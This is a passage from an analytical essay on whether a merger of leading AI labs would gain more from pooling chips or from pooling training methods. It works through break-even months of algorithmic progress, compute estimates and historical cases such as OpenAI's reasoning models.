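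The lab with the most chips may not have the best models, though. Anthropic now leads on the Intelligence Index, and for it the same merger would have been worth 5.1x. That gain has probably fallen since, because Anthropic's spending on compute is growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. The leader can also get chips, like methods, without a merger. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) describes Anthropic's agreement to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. On the end-of-2025 figures, that deal alone would cut Anthropic's gain from 5.1x to 4.1x.

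In May, Epoch AI expected Anthropic and OpenAI to take a growing share of the world's compute. If two equal labs ended up with nearly all of it, merging them would give a chip gain of only 2x. But Kan and colleagues project that Meta will have more compute than either Anthropic or OpenAI by the end of 2026, which is evidence against compute concentrating in those two labs.

A government could also take chips from outside the labs, which together used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of that compute, about 14 million H100-equivalents, or eight times what OpenAI was using. But taking all of it would cut off cloud customers and shut down the systems that choose what people see on Instagram. A government could also seize these chips for a single lab, without a merger. The calculations below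 use 3.5x and 4.5x as the gain from a merger.

### The break-even point

Since better methods and more chips are interchangeable in effective compute, a chip gain can be converted into months of algorithmic progress. If the field's methods improve by a factor of g each year, a chip gain of G is worth

months = 12 × ln G / ln g

At the rate of progress that Ho and colleagues estimated, 6x a year, a 4.5x gain from pooling chips equals about ten months of progress (12 × ln 4.5 / ln 6). Pooling methods would match that only if the strongest lab lacked methods worth ten months of the whole field's progress. The table gives the break-even point for other chip gains and rates of progress.

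| Chip gain | 2.7x a year | 6x a year | 36x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 8.4 months | 4.6 months | 2.3 months |
| 3.5x | 15.1 months | 8.4 months | 4.2 months |
| 4.5x | 18.2 months | 10.1 months | 5.0 months |
| 5.1x | 19.7 months | 10.9 months | 5.5 months |

A lab can lack ten months' worth of methods without being ten months behind any single rival. For example, each of four rivals might have two and a half months' worth of methods that the leader lacks, with no overlap. But some of the gain disappears when methods are combined. If two-thirds survives, the rivals need about 15 months' worth in total, or 3.8 months each, for the leader to gain ten months.

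Nearly four months of progress is a lot by recent standards. According to Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, but no model since has led for much more than three months. A short lead in capability doesn't prove that labs know the same things. Still, if labs typically had nearly four months of progress that nobody else could match, longer leads would probably be more common.

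### Three possible sizes

Nobody has measured the gain from pooling the leading labs' methods, so the best available comparison uses a range of values.

For a gain of 1.2x, each of the four rivals needs only about two weeks' worth of methods that the leader lacks. A gain of this size would make sense if Anthropic is right that it trains more efficiently than its peers, and if big labs quickly absorb whatever smaller ones discover. Integrating the methods could also reduce a larger gain to about 1.2x by taking up researchers' time. A leader that lacked only two 1.2x methods would gain about 1.3x.

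A gain of 2x would require each rival to have about seven and a half weeks' worth of progress from methods that no other lab has. If secrets last six months, that is 29% of each rival's progress over that time. Five missing methods worth 1.2x each would give slightly less than 2x after the discount for interaction, and replacing one of them with a 2x method would give more. The experiments on combining public methods would suggest a gain of about 2x if the leader is missing a handful of useful methods.

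A 5x gain requires either four months' worth of methods from each rival or one large discovery. For example, a single method worth 2.8x would be enough when combined with small methods worth 1.8x in total. Efficiency gaps this large occur between companies. Josephson notes that DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 in 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta used 30.8 million hours on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1 405B. Meta could have gained a lot from a merger if it had been the strongest lab in 2024 and DeepSeek had kept its methods to itself, but neither was true, as is typical when gaps are very large.

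Since the gains multiply, the table divides the credit between methods and chips on a logarithmic scale.

| Pooling gain | Joint gain with 3.5x chips | Methods' share | Joint gain with 4.5x chips | Methods' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 4.2x | 13% | 5.4x | 11% |
| 2x | 7x | 36% | 9x | 32% |
| 5x | 17.5x | 56% | 22.5x | 52% |

If pooling methods yields a 2x gain, it supplies about a third of the joint gain from pooling methods and chips. Of the cases considered here, only the 5x gain exceeds the gain from pooling chips.

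The joint gain also amounts to a lead in time. If training compute grows 4.4x a year and methods improve 6x a year, effective compute grows about 26x a year. A 4.5x gain from pooling chips then puts the merged project about five and a half months ahead of where the leader would have been alone. Adding a 2x gain from pooling methods extends the lead to about eight months. Berg and Ho's one-year lead is longer because it counts only growth in compute.

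### What a method can do that a chip can't

Merging five labs' chips moves computing power from four programmes to one without adding to the country's total. A lab that shares a training method, however, can keep using it. Both kinds of pooling would help a government that wanted the strongest possible single model. A government that wanted to raise the country's total AI output would gain nothing from moving chips unless the new owner used them better, but it could benefit from shared methods on every chip in the country.

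This also affects which labs are worth including. Adding xAI to a merger of the other four would raise total compute by 11%. If xAI had one method worth 1.2x in effective compute that the others lacked, and two-thirds of the gain survived, that method would raise effective compute by 13%, slightly more than all its chips would. Smaller companies would add even less compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A government would have little reason to merge companies as small as these two except for their people and ideas.

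A better method also reduces the compute that research requires. Labs use most of their research and development compute for experiments, not final training runs. If a pooled method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, researchers can run twice as many experiments on the same chips, at least when the method works at the scale of those experiments.

Extra chips speed up research too, and probably by more. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

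pace of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, giving the same staff 3.5 times the research compute speeds up progress about 1.8-fold. A lab that had been improving its methods 6x a year would instead improve them about 23x, an extra gain of nearly 4x after one year. Halving the compute each experiment needs speeds up progress only 1.4-fold, for an extra gain of about 1.9x.

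These extra gains are probably too high. The formula as used here doesn't account for ideas getting harder to find, and a lab that suddenly got 3.5 times the compute might not have enough good experiments to run. The rivals were also using those chips for their own experiments, and some of the results would have reached the leader. Tadepalli developed the argument for a different purpose, to show that extra compute explains much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic that METR attributed mainly to AI.

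Others tie methods even more closely to compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) models how spending on compute spills over into better algorithms, and concludes that growth in the length of tasks AI can complete must be proportional to growth in compute. The model assumes that software alone cannot drive a runaway acceleration. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that algorithmic progress may have been steady because compute budgets grew steadily, at about 4.1x a year, and not because researchers made discoveries at a steady rate.

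If that is right, the break-even calculation treats methods and chips as separate when they partly overlap. Some of the ten months of algorithmic progress would itself come from having more chips, and by crediting that progress to methods, the table would understate what chips contribute over time. IT之家 reports a similar view from McCandlish, who credits algorithms with much of the recent progress but still calls compute an important foundation for AI research.

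### How long each gain lasts

The gain from a one-time exchange that doubles the leader's effective compute disappears within six months if the leader would have matched all its rivals' methods by then anyway. If the labs keep sharing, new private methods replace the ones that would have leaked, and the merged project keeps about twice the effective compute the leader would have had alone.

The gain from a one-time transfer of chips fades too, though less completely. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. If OpenAI received all four rivals' existing chips, but not the ones they have on order, its compute would rise to 3.5 times the original. At the same growth rate, OpenAI would have had four times its original compute a year later without the transfer, and the transferred chips would multiply that total by only 1.6. To keep the full gain, the merged project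 would also have to take over its rivals' contracts and the revenue and other funding that pay for them.

Pooled chips would help sooner than pooled methods. A merged project could start running experiments on rented or transferred Nvidia chips within weeks, whereas a full model built with pooled methods might take 6 to 15 months. Until then, chips would provide most of the benefit, even if the methods were eventually worth more.

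### Scale-dependent methods

The gains from pooling methods and pooling chips reinforce each other when a method works better in larger runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly easy loss target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one.

For a merger, the effect would probably be modest. In Davidson's invented example, mixture of experts gives a 1.1x gain at 10^20 FLOP and a 4x gain at 10^25. If the gain grows steadily on a logarithmic scale, each tenfold increase in compute raises it by about 1.3x, and a 4.5-fold increase raises it by about 1.18x. One such method would turn a joint gain of 9x into about 10.6x, and three would turn it into about 15x. The extra gain counts toward pooling only if the leader lacked the method.

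More chips would also let the merged project test ideas that no single lab has enough compute to test at the right scale. Josephson calls hardware and algorithms complements for this reason. But a method found that way would be new, so it wouldn't count toward the gain from pooling existing methods.

### Chips that can't work together

The comparison depends on the merged project being able to use its chips for one purpose. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) explains that H100-equivalents compare chips by their peak number of simple calculations per second. They don't measure how fast a chip can exchange data with a different kind of chip, so a total in H100-equivalents doesn't guarantee that the chips can be used together.

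Google holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, almost 4 million of them TPUs, according to Epoch AI. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had around 500,000 H100-equivalents of Amazon's Trainium2 chips at one site in Indiana. If the largest training run had to use only Nvidia chips, they would come mainly from OpenAI, Meta and xAI. Those three had about 3.4 million H100-equivalents between them, mostly Nvidia, or 1.9 times OpenAI's total. For that run, a 2x gain from pooling methods would add slightly more effective compute than pooling the chips.

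But the project would still need chips for other work. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to serve customers, and much of the rest went to experiments. If the merged project moved that work to TPUs and Trainium chips, it could free Nvidia chips for the big run. The move would take engineers' time but recover much of the lost gain from pooling chips.

Distance between sites could be a bigger problem. If a run had to fit inside one data centre, and the leader already had the largest one, a merger would not allow a bigger run until somebody built a larger site, so pooled methods would provide all of the immediate gain. Labs can spread a run over several sites, as Google did with Gemini Ultra, but that requires fast connections between the sites. Berg and Ho calculate that their 2027 run would need 7.4 gigawatts at a single site, more than New York City uses on average. They think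 a government could arrange that much power.

They are more worried about steps that take time no matter how many chips a project has. Labs usually do a series of smaller runs to test a large one, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more staff than expected. This is a serious obstacle to a run hundreds of times larger than any before it, but less of one to a 4.5-fold increase, which is about one normal year's growth.

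### Faster progress in 2026

A month's worth of private methods is worth more when methods improve faster. At 6x a year, a month of progress multiplies effective compute by 1.16, and at 36x a year it multiplies it by 1.35. If the rivals still had the same number of months' worth of private methods at the faster rate, a pooling gain of 2x would become 4x, which is above the newer estimate of the chip gain and close to the older one. If labs also copied each other twice as quickly, the pooling gain would stay at 2x.

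The whole field may not have sped up this much. Cotra and colleagues found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has been falling about seven times faster since February, but gw thinks this comes from two years of delayed improvements arriving together.

The LessWrong user nostalgebraist makes a related argument about Anthropic in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. On Epoch AI's capability index, OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models, but Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025. Because each lab sped up only once, the frontier is not advancing four times as fast as before. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic's acceleration came from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which it adopted later than OpenAI.

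If so, Anthropic's recent speed is a poor guide to how fast everyone's methods will improve. But the same history suggests that a lab can go a year without the full benefit of a major method, which supports the third premise of the argument for pooling. DeepSeek published a way to train a reasoning model in January 2025, so Anthropic can't have lacked the basic idea. It may have lacked the chips or the practical knowledge to use the method at large scale, or it may have had other priorities.

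The very fast rates in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually Be 60x per Year* would cut the break-even point for a 4.5x chip gain to 4.4–6.5 months. But catch-up rates would be a reasonable guide only if the strongest lab led because of its chips and had much worse methods than its rivals.

### A large secret at another lab

A single method that multiplied effective compute by 10 would outweigh any of the merger's chip gains. OpenAI may have had something like this in the summer of 2024, when its public model GPT-4o was arguably worse than Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It was then developing o1, which it previewed that September. Reporters had been writing about a secret reasoning project at OpenAI since November 2023.

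If the two companies had merged that summer, their combined compute would have been about 3.4 times Anthropic's, given that Anthropic's cloud computing bill was reportedly a little over 40% of OpenAI's in 2024. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to about 10x more pretraining compute. For Anthropic, pooling methods would have been worth far more than pooling chips, at least for tasks where long reasoning helps.

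For OpenAI, the same merger would have added only about 1.4x in compute and nothing from the reasoning method, which OpenAI already had. The result therefore depends on whether the strongest lab is the one with the best public model or the one with the best model in development. In the summer of 2024, an outsider could reasonably have chosen Anthropic as the strongest, while someone who had seen OpenAI's unreleased work would probably have chosen OpenAI.

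A government planning a merger would have the same difficulty today. It could ask every lab to disclose its unreleased methods before deciding, but a lab with a 10x method would have good reason to keep it secret until it had used it to take the lead. OpenAI took the lead less than a year after the first press reports about its method, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later.
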